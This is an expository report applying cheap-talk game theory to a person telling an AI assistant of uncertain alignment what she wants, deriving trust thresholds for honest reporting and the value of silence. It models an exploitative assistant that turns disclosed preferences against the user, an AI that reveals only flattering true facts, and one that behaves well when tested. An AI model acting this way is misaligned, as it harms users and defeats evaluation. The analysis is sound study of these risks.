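# Cheap-talk models of a human reporting preferences to an assistant of uncertain alignment

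## The game and its two extreme cases

A cheap-talk game is an economic model of communication in which one player knows something and sends a free, uncheckable message about it to a second player, who then takes an action that affects both. Economists have applied such games to hiring, bargaining and politics since the 1980s. They also fit a newer situation, in which a person tells an AI assistant what she wants. She knows her own preference, and the assistant must learn it from her to serve her well. But she does not know the assistant's goals, and the information that lets a well-meaning assistant help her would let a hostile one exploit her. We can use the game to study what she should say and how much the assistant can learn from it.

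### Players, moves and trust

The human is the sender and the assistant is the receiver. Chance first determines the human's preference θ and the assistant's type. The human sees only her preference, and the assistant sees only its own type. The human then sends a report m or chooses not to use the assistant. After receiving a report, the assistant acts and the game ends.

An aligned assistant has the human's own payoff as its payoff. An exploitative assistant gains what she loses, so accurate information makes it more harmful. (There is also the biased assistant, which wants an action shifted by a fixed amount from the one she wants. It can wait until the two extremes are clear.) The human gives probability t to the assistant being aligned. This number is her trust, 1 − t is her suspicion, and both players know it. If the aligned type answers the report m with the action a₁(m) and the exploitative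 type answers it with a₀(m), then a human with preference θ and payoff function u expects

t · u(a₁(m), θ) + (1 − t) · u(a₀(m), θ).

Most of the difficulty arises because the same m appears in both terms. The human cannot tell the truth to the aligned assistant and something else to the exploitative one. She also cannot learn anything about the assistant's type before she speaks, because the assistant moves only once, at the end.

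Her report is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, described as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. For example, someone who tells a shopping assistant that she wants a quiet dishwasher loses nothing by saying so and doesn't commit to buying one, and nobody can check whether it is true. Formally, neither player's payoff depends on the message once the sender's information and the receiver's action are fixed (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*). Talk can still affect payoffs by changing how people respond, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to think otherwise.

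### What counts as an equilibrium

The standard solution for such games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Wolitzky's MIT lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2024), list three conditions. Every report the sender uses must be a best choice for her, given how the receiver responds to reports. The receiver's action after each report must be a best choice given what he then believes. His beliefs must follow Bayes' rule after every report that some sender actually sends. When the receiver has a hidden type, as the assistant does, the second condition must hold for each type separately.

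In Farrell and Rabin's hiring example, a company called Rayco wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Only Sally knows her ability, and Rayco initially considers the two equally likely. Rayco gets 1 from placing an able Sally correctly, 3 from placing a less able Sally correctly, and 0 from a mistake. Sally also gets 0 in the wrong job and a positive payoff in the right one. A lie would put her in the wrong job, so she reports her ability truthfully and Rayco believes her. This is a *truthful* (or separating) equilibrium, in which different types send different reports and the receiver learns the type. Sally could use any two words for high and low, as long as Rayco understands the code.

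Now suppose the demanding job pays better, so that Sally wants it whatever her ability. Both types then claim high ability, which is called *pooling*. Rayco learns nothing from the claim, so it still considers the two types equally likely and offers the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding job. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what Rayco would believe if Sally said "my ability is low", because neither type sends that report in this equilibrium, so the description of the equilibrium has to specify that belief. If Rayco would still consider the types equally likely, it would offer the same job, so Sally would gain nothing by switching and pooling is an equilibrium.

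In a *babbling* equilibrium, the reports carry no information and the receiver ignores them. If Sally tosses a coin to decide what to say in the first version of the game, where she has no reason to lie, Rayco is right to ignore her. And since Rayco ignores her, she may as well toss the coin. Sobel gives a short proof that every cheap-talk game with an equilibrium has a babbling equilibrium, even when the two players want exactly the same thing.

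### The usual game runs the other way

Most work that applies cheap talk to AI makes the AI the sender, which has private information and advises a human who decides. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on eight language models. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to match that number. The stated payoff rule rewarded the model for getting the receiver to choose the true number plus a fixed bias. Theory predicts vague messages that name only a range. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias, so a receiver who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the true number. At the largest bias, their messages carried about 4.5 times the information that the most informative equilibrium allows.

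*The Confidence Game* (2026) is closer to the present game in one respect, because the user does not know whether the AI agent is honest or strategic. But the agent still makes the report, on whether its task is easy or hard, and the user must decide whether to believe it. In the present game, the human makes the report and does not know how the assistant will use it.

Economists have tended to model AI as a technology that cuts costs or supplies information. In *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024) argue that a generative model is sometimes better treated as an economic agent with its own information and preferences. Those preferences come from its training and design, may differ from the user's, and are outside the user's control. In one of their examples, delegated search, the user knows her utility function and the AI knows which options are feasible,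 but neither knows what the other knows. The user reports a utility function, and the AI returns the feasible option with the highest reported utility after subtracting a penalty fixed by its designer.

Immorlica and colleagues give a numerical example in which an AI writes an email that can be funny or professional. The user's taste is a pair of weights on the two qualities, whose squares sum to 1. The designer has put a penalty of 0.2 on the funny email, so if the only options are the two extreme emails, the AI writes the funny one only if the reported weight on humour is above 0.8. A user who slightly prefers humour has a true weight just over 0.71, so she does best to exaggerate. But if the AI could also write an email that is professional and fairly funny, and she doesn't know it, she may miss out on that email by exaggerating when a milder report would have got it. The researchers also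 observe that a user who knows the penalty and the feasible options exactly, and may report any function she likes, can cancel the misalignment by adding the penalty to her report.

That remedy depends on the penalty being known and the AI taking the report at face value, and neither condition holds in the game with a hidden type. An exploitative assistant draws its own conclusions from her report, including that she may be lying. A lie that did protect her from an exploitative assistant would also worsen the service she gets from an aligned one.

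### The running example

The human wants A or B, each with probability one half. These could be two products in an online shop. An assistant that knows which one she wants can find her a good offer on it or quietly raise its price. An aligned assistant that doesn't know her preference can still provide generic service, meaning something useful such as a decent comparison of both products. Her payoffs are as follows.

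| What happens | The assistant picks the one she wants | The assistant picks the other one |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned assistant tailors its service | 10 | 0 |
| Exploitative assistant targets a product | −30 | 0 |

Generic service gives the human a payoff of 8 whichever product she wants, and not using the assistant gives her 0. The aligned assistant gets the same payoff as she does. The exploitative assistant gets the negative of her payoff, so a correct hit gives it 30 and her −30.

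These figures are illustrative and don't come from a published paper. Conclusions about A and B, here and later, are calculated from the table. Each published theorem is attributed to whoever proved or stated it.

Suppose the assistant thinks the human wants A with probability p. An aligned assistant earns 10p from tailoring its service to A and 8 from generic service, so it tailors to A only when p is above 0.8. At 50–50, tailoring would earn only 5 on average, so it provides generic service. An exploitative assistant targets whichever product she is more likely to want, however uncertain it is, and at 50–50 she loses 15 on average.

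### Full trust: common interests

Suppose t = 1 and the assistant believes what the human reports. She gets 10 if she reports truthfully and 0 if she says B when she wants A. She has no reason to lie and the assistant has no reason to doubt her, so honesty is an equilibrium. Wolitzky states the general result that a fully revealing equilibrium exists when sender and receiver have the same payoffs. Once informed, the receiver picks the action that is best for both, so the sender cannot gain by lying.

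Babbling is also an equilibrium. In it, the assistant ignores her report and provides generic service, and she gets 8. So under full trust, an honest report is worth 2 to her, the difference between her payoffs from tailored and generic service.

A branch of AI research assumes this case. In an *assistance game*, a human and a machine act together to maximize the human's payoff, which only she knows and the machine has to infer from her actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) defines the best-known version as a two-player game with identical payoffs, and notes that the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Later work has changed much else but kept the shared reward. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled the approach from toy problems with about ten possible goals to one with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Corrigible Assistance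 in One Round* and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, both from 2026, still give both players a common reward that depends on something only the human observes.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give the closest published model of the running example at t = 1 in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They recast the assistance game as a signalling game in which the human sends a robot a set of her preferences between pairs of options, and sending it does not itself reduce her payoff. They prove that the honest message is always her best one. The proof is short because the robot maximises her payoff.

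A human whose choices contain random error may value one option more and yet be about to pick the other. Benavoli and colleagues concede that if she knows this in advance, she does best in a single round by misleading the robot about her real valuation, so that it agrees with the choice she is about to make. They expect this advantage to disappear over repeated rounds, but they leave the proof to future work and assume honesty from there on.

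The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, belongs to the same family. A machine can act at once, shut itself down, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the machine is unsure what the human wants, and she is rational and fully informed, it loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption that she knows everything the machine knows. Its main example shows what a report can do when the two have the same interests. A human wants some files deleted. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. Running matching code has a payoff of 3 on the old version and 5 on the new one. Running code for the old version on the new one has a payoff of −1, and running code for the new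 version on the old one has a payoff of −5. All four combinations are equally likely.

An assistant that always asks before running the code earns the pair 1 on average. The best policy without conversation has the assistant run old-version code without asking, and it earns 1.75. If the human can first say which version she has, the code runs exactly when it fits, and the average rises to 2 (calculated from Garber and colleagues' payoffs). Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the human can report everything she has observed, some optimal policy has the assistant never defer to her. She then hands over both the information and the decision, which is safe only because the model assumes a common payoff (t = 1).

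### No trust: opposed interests

Suppose instead that t = 0 and the human has to deal with the assistant. Honesty is not an equilibrium, because if she reports truthfully and the assistant believes her, she loses 30, whereas she would have lost nothing by lying. Systematic lying is not an equilibrium either, because an assistant that expects her to name the wrong product will target the one she didn't name. Whatever pattern her reports follow, the assistant gains by using it to infer her preference, which gives her a reason to deviate from it.

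The game is now zero-sum, and Wolitzky gives the general result that every equilibrium of such a game has the same payoffs as babbling. In the running example, the human can choose her report by tossing a coin, which leaves the assistant's belief at 50–50 and limits her average loss to 15. The assistant can ignore the report and toss a coin to choose its action, which guarantees it an average gain of 15. Her average payoff in any equilibrium is therefore exactly −15.

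In this example, no information gets through at all. If some report moved the assistant's belief away from 50–50, the assistant would target the likelier product and hit more than half the time after that report, so its average gain would exceed 15. The 15 is an average over the human's two possible preferences. If the assistant always targets A, which is also a best reply to babbling, a human who wants A loses 30 and one who wants B loses nothing.

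Of course she usually doesn't have to deal with it. If she can walk away she does, and gets 0.

Wolitzky adds that the result requires one player's gain to equal the other's loss exactly, so it does not extend to players who merely rank the outcomes in opposite order. The exploitative assistant in the example meets this condition by construction. A real adversary that wanted her money but had no interest in her losses as such might not meet it, and the zero-sum theorem would then not rule out some honest communication.

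### Between the extremes

The stakes are higher when the assistant is exploitative. Telling the truth to an aligned assistant gains her 2 over telling it nothing. If an exploitative assistant believes her, she loses 30 by telling the truth, compared with 15 by staying silent. When she doesn't know which type she faces, her best choice also depends on t, which is rarely 0 or 1 in practice. She has limited evidence about an assistant's aims, and an exploitative assistant could imitate good behaviour when tested.

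Real assistants also sit between the extremes in another sense, because their goals may overlap only partly with the user's. Hasani Balyani and colleagues mention recommenders that optimise for engagement, sales assistants that optimise for purchases and negotiating agents that optimise for concessions. None of these aims to harm the user. Immorlica and colleagues give an example of damage without malice. A user can buy a safe product worth 0 to her, or a risky one worth 2 if both of its features are good and −1 otherwise. Each feature is good half the time, and the AI may reveal one of them. It never states anything false, but its payoff rises with how much its message improves the user's apparent prospects at that moment, so it reveals a good feature whenever there is one. When she hears of a good feature, she can therefore infer only that the two are not both bad. The risky product is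 then worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 2 = 0 to her, the same as the safe one, so she gains nothing from the advice even though it is accurate.

Known partial conflict of interest and uncertainty about the receiver's type are different problems, and economics has far more to offer on the first. According to Wolitzky, Schelling noted in 1960 that cheap talk behaves differently under common and opposed interests, and thinking about the cases in between led to the founding model in Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In that model, the sender knows the receiver's motives.

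Few papers study the exact game described above. Assistance games include the human's private preference but fix t at 1, and Garber and colleagues list dropping the common payoff as future work. Immorlica and colleagues let the user misreport, but to an AI whose penalty she knows. *The Confidence Game* hides the AI's type but makes the AI the sender. Most of the usable theorems therefore come from economic models in which the receiver is an employer or another human decision-maker, and each needs to be checked to see whether it holds when the sender cannot see the receiver's motives.

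## How much trust honest reporting needs

A human reporting to an assistant of unknown type is much like someone making one public statement to a friend and an enemy at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out when such a speaker can be honest. Their answer also gives a simple rule for how much trust the human needs to report honestly.

### One speaker and two listeners

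The speaker knows whether the state is s₁ or s₂, but the two listeners, Q and R, don't. The speaker makes a claim about the state, and each listener then picks one of two actions. In each cell below, the speaker's payoff comes first and the listener's second.

| Action | True state s₁ | True state s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Q takes q₁ | v₁, x₁ | 0, 0 |
| Q takes q₂ | 0, 0 | v₂, x₂ |
| R takes r₁ | w₁, y₁ | 0, 0 |
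| R takes r₂ | 0, 0 | w₂, y₂ |

All the x's and y's are positive, so each listener wants her action to match the state. The v's and w's can have either sign. If v₁ is negative, for example, the speaker would rather Q did not find out that the state is s₁. The speaker's payoff is the sum of what he gets from Q and from R, and neither listener's payoff depends on what the other does.

Suppose the speaker talks to Q in private and she believes him. Telling the truth gets him v₁ in state s₁ and v₂ in state s₂, while lying gets him 0 in either state. An honest equilibrium with Q alone therefore exists when neither v₁ nor v₂ is negative, and the same holds for R with w₁ and w₂. In public, both listeners hear the same claim, so telling the truth gets him v₁ + w₁ in s₁ and v₂ + w₂ in s₂. Honesty is then an equilibrium when neither sum is negative.

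Proposition 1 of Farrell and Gibbons follows. If the speaker has reason to be honest with each listener in private, he has reason to be honest with both in public, because the sum of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. The converse fails because a large positive number can outweigh a small negative one. These conditions don't depend on the probability of the two states, which affects what the listeners do when they learn nothing, but not whether the speaker does better by telling the truth than by lying.

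### From two listeners to one assistant

The two listeners in Farrell and Gibbons's model both exist, whereas an assistant has only one type, and the human doesn't know which. This report applies their model to the assistant by treating Q as the aligned type and R as the exploitative type, and multiplying the human's payoffs with them by t and 1 − t. Farrell and Gibbons did not prove that this step is valid. Sapiro-Gheiler (2021) mentions the same equivalence in a footnote to *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences*, where one receiver of unknown type can stand for a population of receivers of known types whom the sender addresses publicly. In his model the sender commits in advance to a rule for what she will reveal, so the footnote supports the idea but doesn't prove it for cheap talk.

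The payoffs have to add up. Farrell and Gibbons assume this to keep their model simple, but for the human it follows from the fact that she is maximizing an expected payoff, which is a weighted sum by definition. (The figures have to include her attitude to risk. If a 25% chance of losing 30 frightens her more than an average loss of 7.5 suggests, the 30 should be a bigger number.)

Each type must also act on its own belief about her preference, regardless of what the other type would do. This is a mild assumption, because only one type acts in any play of the game. Both types start from the same odds and hear the same report.

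But an assistant may also have evidence of its own, such as the human's browsing history. *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2009) shows that such evidence can discourage honesty. In its model, the speaker and listener each receive an imperfect signal of the truth, and each gets a small bonus if the listener takes the action that player favours. The listener overrules the speaker when the listener's own signal suggests the speaker is wrong. This stops the speaker's worst lies from affecting the decision, so the speaker risks less by lying. If the speaker's signal is right 90% of the time and each player's bonus is a fifth of the value of a correct decision, the paper's formula implies that full honesty breaks down once the listener's signal is right more than about 86% of the time. The problem disappears if the speaker's signal is perfect. The human in the running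 example knows exactly what she wants, so an assistant that believes her has no use for weaker evidence, and the translation still holds. It is less secure for people who are unsure of their own preferences.

The last premise is that she cannot speak to one type privately. It holds because both types receive the same report. Farrell and Gibbons compare speaking privately with Q, privately with R, and publicly with both, and only the public conversation is open to her.

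Farrell and Gibbons give each listener two actions, while the aligned assistant in the running example has a third, generic service. They point out that their existence results don't change when a listener has an extra action to use when she has learned nothing. In an honest equilibrium, the aligned assistant always learns the preference, so it never uses generic service.

### The threshold

Let v be what the human gains when an aligned assistant acts on her true preference instead of the wrong one, and let L be what she loses when an exploitative assistant does so. If the assistant believes her, the truth beats a lie when

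t · v − (1 − t) · L ≥ 0, which is the same as t ≥ L / (v + L).

In the running example, v is 10 and L is 30, so she needs a trust of at least 30/40 = 0.75. Only the ratio of L to v matters. If the possible loss equals the possible gain, a trust of 0.5 is enough. If the loss is ten times the gain, she needs about 0.91, and if it is a hundred times the gain, about 0.99. So a person could reasonably tell an assistant what kind of dishwasher she wants but refuse to tell it about her debts.

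Both v and L measure how much her payoff changes when she tells the truth instead of lying. Suppose her payoff from being sent the wrong product by an aligned assistant were −5 instead of 0. Then v would be 15 and the threshold would fall to 30/45, or about 0.67. Honest reporting needs less trust when an aligned assistant can do real damage by acting on a lie. It also needs less trust when an exploitative assistant can hurt her even with the wrong information, because the truth then exposes her to less additional harm.

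With more than two possible preferences, the same comparison must favor the truth over every possible lie. Wolitzky's lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give the general condition for a fully revealing equilibrium when the receiver has a single best action in each state, which is that no false claim may earn the sender more than the true one, whatever she knows. For an assistant of unknown type, this condition applies to the weighted payoffs.

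At a trust of exactly 0.75, the human's average payoff from telling the truth is 0, the same as from lying or not using the assistant. She has no incentive to lie, but since honesty gains her nothing, she may well prefer to say nothing about her preference.

### Five cases

Farrell and Gibbons sort their games into five cases by comparing what the speaker can honestly say in private with what he can honestly say in public. When the listener is an assistant, speaking "in private" means that the human knows the assistant's type for certain.

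The case they call *subversion* is the most important one here. The speaker could be honest with one listener alone, but the presence of the other prevents it. In the running example, this happens at every level of trust between 0 and 0.75. At t = 0.7, for example, the human gains 7 on average by telling the truth to the aligned type and loses 9 on average by telling it to the exploitative type. She would lie if the assistant believed her, so it cannot take her reports at face value. The assistant is probably aligned, and if so it would use the truth to help her, but it still cannot get a fully honest report. In the paper's milder examples, the author of a letter of recommendation may be less frank if the candidate will read it, and heads of state who had to negotiate in public might only posture.

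Above the threshold, the same two types produce *one-sided discipline*, in which a speaker who would lie to one listener in private tells both the truth in public because he needs the other to know it. At t = 0.8, the truth gives the human 8 − 6 = 2 on average and a lie gives her 0. The exploitative assistant also benefits, because it learns a preference that she would never have revealed to it alone. Farrell and Gibbons describe a company that talks about its prospects while both investors and a potential competitor are listening. The company tells the truth if investors matter more to it, so the competitor learns something too, but if the competitor matters more, investors learn nothing.

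Changing the stakes while keeping trust fixed can also move the human from one case to the other. At a trust of 0.7, she can be honest as long as an exploitative assistant could make her lose no more than about 23. At a trust of 0.9, that limit rises to 90.

In *full communication*, the speaker can be honest with each listener separately and therefore with both together. Suppose the human is sure the shopping assistant is on her side but doesn't know whether it is excellent or mediocre. A true report gains her 10 if it is excellent and 4 if it is mediocre, so she should tell the truth whatever odds she gives to each. Uncertainty about the assistant's type therefore does no harm unless one of the types might use the truth against her.

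*No communication* means there is no honest equilibrium in private or in public. This happens if one possible assistant would raise the price of the product the human wants and the other would sell her preference to an aggressive marketer. She has no reason to tell the truth to either, and being unsure which one she faces doesn't give her a reason.

In the remaining case, *mutual discipline*, the speaker cannot be honest with either listener alone but can be honest with both together, because the two listeners tempt the speaker to lie in opposite directions. In the paper's examples, a company wants its bond raters to think that profits are high and its union to think that they are low, and a politician wants liberals and conservatives each to think that he is on their side.

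Suppose one of two rival manufacturers secretly runs the assistant. If the maker of A runs it, a customer who says she wants A gets a real discount on A, worth 10 to her if she does want it, and a customer who says she wants B is charged a hidden fee of 6 on B. If the maker of B runs it, the reverse happens. An offer on the product she doesn't want is worth nothing to her. If she knows that the maker of A is in charge, she will say "A" whatever she wants, so her report is uninformative. But if she thinks the two makers are equally likely, the truth earns her (10 − 6)/2 = 2 on average and a lie earns her 0. She therefore reports honestly even though neither possible assistant is aligned, which means t = 0. The threshold L/(v + L) doesn't apply to this pair because it was derived for an aligned type and an exploitative type.

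She is honest here because she doesn't know which maker is in charge of the assistant. Full honesty is possible only while she gives each maker a probability of at least 0.375. If she wanted B and became 70% sure that the maker of A was in charge, the truth would earn her 3 − 4.2 = −1.2 on average, and she would say "A". A disclosure rule that named the assistant's owner would therefore end honest reporting in this example. Full honesty also depends on gains that exceed losses. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, no odds would make both those who want A and those who want B report honestly.

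Proposition 1 rules out a sixth case, mutual subversion, in which the speaker could be honest with each listener separately but not with both together. McLean (2008), in the master's thesis *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that something like it can occur with three states. The speaker can then reveal one state and blur the other two, and in some games he can tell each listener something in private but can tell them nothing in public. She gives the example of someone explaining a plan to two sponsors who support its aim but want opposite methods. With any number of states, a speaker who can be fully honest with each listener in private can still be fully honest with both in public, because the same sums apply. But a human with three or more possible preferences might be able to give useful hints to either type of assistant if she knew which she had, and none if she didn't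 know. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, found that subversion and mutual discipline can also occur with a continuum of states and listeners who are biased by fixed amounts.

### When some people have more to lose

So far, people who want A and people who want B have had the same amount at stake. Now let A be a treatment for a condition that people prefer to hide, and B an ordinary cold remedy. Someone who wants A can lose 30 to an exploitative assistant, while someone who wants B can lose only 5. Both still gain 10 when an aligned assistant matches their preference.

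Taken separately, the thresholds are 0.75 for people who want A (the treatment) and 5/15, or about 0.33, for people who want B (the cold remedy). If trust is 0.6, someone who wants B expects 6 − 2 = 4 from an honest report that the assistant believes, so she reports honestly. Someone who wants A expects 6 − 12 = −6 from honesty and 0 from claiming to want B. If the assistant believed every request for the cold remedy, people who wanted the treatment would make that request too. The assistant therefore cannot fully believe these requests, even when they come from people who want the remedy and have little to lose. Full honesty requires a trust of at least 0.75 from everybody, because people who want the treatment have the most to lose and need that much trust to report honestly.

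Farrell and Gibbons consider only equilibria in which nobody randomizes, and some honesty can survive below the threshold if people do. At a trust of 0.6, and with the two preferences equally common, there is an equilibrium in which everyone who wants B says so and people who want A admit it five times in six. A request for B is then genuine six times in seven. That is enough for an aligned assistant, which tailors its service once it is more than 80% sure. The exploitative assistant is indifferent, because a one-in-seven chance of taking 30 is worth the same to it as a six-in-seven chance of taking 5. If it responds to requests for B by targeting A half the time, people who want A expect −6 whatever they say, so they are willing to randomize. (This assumes that they have to use the assistant. If they can leave and get 0, that is better than −6.)

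This partial honesty depends on the chance that the assistant is aligned. *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) studies games with one receiver of known type who has two actions. Randomizing is allowed. The paper proves that talk can carry information only if both players want the first action in some state and the second action in another. The human and an assistant known to be exploitative never want the same action, so talk between them carries no information, which agrees with the zero-sum result for t = 0.

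### Testing the theory in a laboratory

Battaglini and Makarov (2010) ran the first experiment on Farrell and Gibbons's game in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, using 48 Princeton students in four sessions of twelve. In each round, the computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result only to the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". Listeners saw the message and chose between two actions. Participants earned points based on the toss and the listeners' actions, and were paid a dollar for every 25 points. The computer reshuffled groups and roles after every round.

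The students first played 18 rounds in pairs, with six different payoff tables. Then they played 20 rounds in groups of three, in which the sender sent one message to two listeners. Battaglini and Makarov built each three-player game by combining two of the two-player games, to see what the second listener changed. Each of the five cases had one game, which produced 64 messages.

A sender counted as truthful if the message matched the coin, and a listener counted as believing if she took the action that would have been best for her had the message been true. In theory, the rates of truth-telling and belief should both be 100% where an honest equilibrium exists. Where none exists, the message should be uninformative and both rates should be 50%.

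The theory predicted behavior in pairs fairly well. When the players had common interests, senders told the truth 96.5% of the time and listeners believed them 97% of the time. When their interests conflicted, the rates were 60% and 69%, so senders were somewhat more honest, and listeners a good deal more trusting, than predicted. Earlier experiments had found the same tendency.

| Case | Predicted rate | Sender truthful | Listener 1 believed | Listener 2 believed |
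|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 100% | 92% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 100% | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 50% | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | 50% | 56% | 55% | 70% |

Mutual discipline is the clearest success. Senders told the truth 43% of the time with one of those two listeners alone and 62.5% of the time with the other alone. With both listening, senders told the truth 94% of the time, and both listeners believed them.

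The games of one-sided discipline and subversion bear most directly on the threshold. In both, listener 1 shares the sender's interests and listener 2 has opposed interests. The sender loses 15 points if listener 2 believes the truth. If listener 1 believes it, the sender gains 25 points in the first game and 10 in the second. These games match an assistant that is equally likely to be aligned or exploitative, which means a trust of 0.5. The threshold for honesty is 15/40 = 0.375 in the first game and 15/25 = 0.6 in the second, so the human should be honest in the first and uninformative in the second. The senders' rate of truth-telling fell from 92% in the first game to 80% in the second, while theory predicts a fall to 50%.

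The match is imperfect because the laboratory sender faced two real listeners and collected points from both. A person facing one assistant is gambling, and she may react differently to a 50% chance of being exploited. The stakes were also small, since the 15 points were worth 60 cents.

In each of these two games, one listener trusted the message much less than its accuracy warranted. Under one-sided discipline, the opposed listener treated the message as true only 17% of the time, although it was true 92% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that she considered her own conflict with the sender but overlooked the friendly listener, whose presence kept the sender honest. Under subversion, the friendly listener believed the message only 22% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov regard this as consistent with the theory, since adding an opponent lowered her trust as predicted. But a listener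 who ignored the message would have matched it about half the time, so she was acting as if most messages were lies, although four in five were true.

Under subversion, a truthful message earned the sender about 7 points on average and a false one would have earned about 18 (calculated from those rates of belief, since listeners could not tell the two apart). Senders told the truth anyway, and of the 45 participants whose behaviour as senders could be classified, 38% did so more than 80% of the time both in the three-player games with an honest equilibrium and in those without one. The version published in 2014, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences*, also reports that some people are systematically truthful as senders and trusting as listeners. Mistakes became rarer over the 20 rounds, mostly in the games where a listener's own relationship with the sender was a poor guide to what the sender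 would do.

In ten comparisons between a three-player game and one of its two-player parts, adding a listener changed the senders' behaviour as predicted every time and the listeners' behaviour as predicted in eight. Other experiments give the theory less support. Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues (2013) also found, in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, that speaking in public made people more honest, but by much less than the theory predicts. Li and Peeters, in *Cheap talk with multiple strategically interacting audiences*, had the sender play an established company with a reason to understate demand to two potential competitors. The senders revealed more than they should have and the competitors noticed, but the competitors' market-entry decisions were no more efficient than they could have been without communication.

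## Babbling, pooling and silence

Suppose that, in a shop's records, customers who want A and customers who want B all send the assistant the same message and get the same generic service. Three explanations are possible. The customers may trust the assistant too little for any honest equilibrium to exist. An honest equilibrium may exist, but the assistant expects meaningless reports and the customers expect it to ignore what they write, so both sides are stuck in a babbling equilibrium. Or the customers may be withholding their preference because they do better that way.

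The records look the same in each case, but a clearer way to state preferences could help customers who are stuck. It wouldn't help those who don't trust the assistant, and those who are silent by choice don't need a remedy.

### Why babbling is always an equilibrium

Suppose the human picks her report by a rule that ignores her preference, so that she sends the report m with probability σ(m) whatever she wants. If μ(θ) is the initial probability of the preference θ, Bayes' rule gives the assistant's belief after m as

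σ(m) · μ(θ) / [sum over all θ′ of σ(m) · μ(θ′)] = μ(θ).

The report leaves the assistant's belief unchanged. Bayes' rule puts no condition on beliefs after a report that the human never sends, so we can let both types keep their initial belief there too. The aligned and exploitative types can then each choose a best action given that belief and take it after every report. Every report therefore brings the human the same payoff, so she has no reason to abandon her rule. Each player's behaviour is a best reply to the others', which completes the proof.

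The argument works for any level of trust and any mixture of interests, provided that each type has a best action at the initial belief. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) points out that one equilibrium of a cheap-talk game is therefore trivial to compute. The interesting computational problem is to find the best of any other equilibria.

Sometimes no informative equilibrium exists. In the baseline model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. If one message produced more cooperation than another, every type would send it, and the receiver would learn nothing from it. Babbling is therefore the only stationary equilibrium when one side sends one free message.

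Kamada and Siththaranjan explain why talk between two players with two available actions, say "buy" and "don't buy", is useless unless, for each action, there is a state in which both prefer it. In every state the sender strictly prefers one action, so she sends whichever message makes that action most likely. Suppose there is no state in which both players prefer buying. Then the message that makes buying most likely comes only from states in which the receiver doesn't want to buy. He never buys after hearing it, so no message makes buying more likely than any other.

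If the players agree on each action in some state, informative talk is possible but not guaranteed. Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that it is guaranteed for payoffs of any size only if the players agree in every state. If they disagree in even one, some payoffs rule it out, because the receiver may have so much at stake in that state that he stops following the sender's messages.

### What silence is worth

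In the running example, let the human say "I'd rather not tell you", and suppose the assistant takes this at face value and still considers A and B equally likely. An aligned assistant provides generic service, worth 8 to her. An exploitative one tosses a coin and costs her 15 on average. Silence therefore pays

8t − 15(1 − t) = 23t − 15.

If the assistant believes the human's report, the human's payoff is 40t − 30 when the report is true and 0 when it is a lie. The payoff from not using the assistant is also 0.

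At a trust of 0.8, the human's expected payoff is 2 if she tells the truth, 0 if she lies and 3.4 if she stays silent. Compared with telling the truth, silence lowers her payoff by 2 if the assistant is aligned and raises it by 15 if it is exploitative. Weighted by probability, that is a loss of 1.6 against a gain of 3.

Using the assistant but staying silent is better than not using it when t is above 15/23, or about 0.652. Telling the truth is better than staying silent when 40t − 30 is greater than 23t − 15, which is when t is above 15/17, or about 0.882. So she should not use the assistant when t is below 0.652, should use it but tell it nothing when t is between 0.652 and 0.882, and should tell it what she wants when t is above 0.882.

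| Trust | Truth | Silence | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −6 | −1.2 | Don't use the assistant |
| 0.70 | −2 | 1.1 | Use it and say nothing |
| 0.80 | 2 | 3.4 | Use it and say nothing |
| 0.95 | 8 | 6.85 | Tell it |

Customers who say nothing at 0.70 are below the 0.75 threshold, so no honest equilibrium is available to them, and they wouldn't want one because they would lose 2 on average by telling the truth. At 0.80 they stay silent on purpose, to protect themselves. At 0.95 they are stuck in silence and lose 1.15 each time compared with honesty. They may stay stuck for a long time if they never find out how the assistant would have treated an honest report.

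The upper boundary depends on the coin toss. At 50–50, the exploitative assistant could do equally well by always targeting A. People who want A would then get 8t − 30(1 − t) from silence, which is negative when trust is below about 0.789, so they would leave. The assistant would then be targeting the wrong product, because the remaining customers would all want B. Above 0.789 nobody leaves, so the assistant can keep targeting A. People who want B would then get 8t from silence, which they would prefer to the payoff from telling the truth until trust reached about 0.94.

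### How the assistant interprets silence

Honesty can still be an equilibrium between 0.75 and 0.882, but only if the assistant does not treat silence as uninformative. Suppose both types of assistant assume that a silent customer wants A. Customers who want A then get the same payoff from silence as from saying so, and customers who want B get 0 from silence, as they would from lying. Since no customer gains by staying silent, they may as well be honest.

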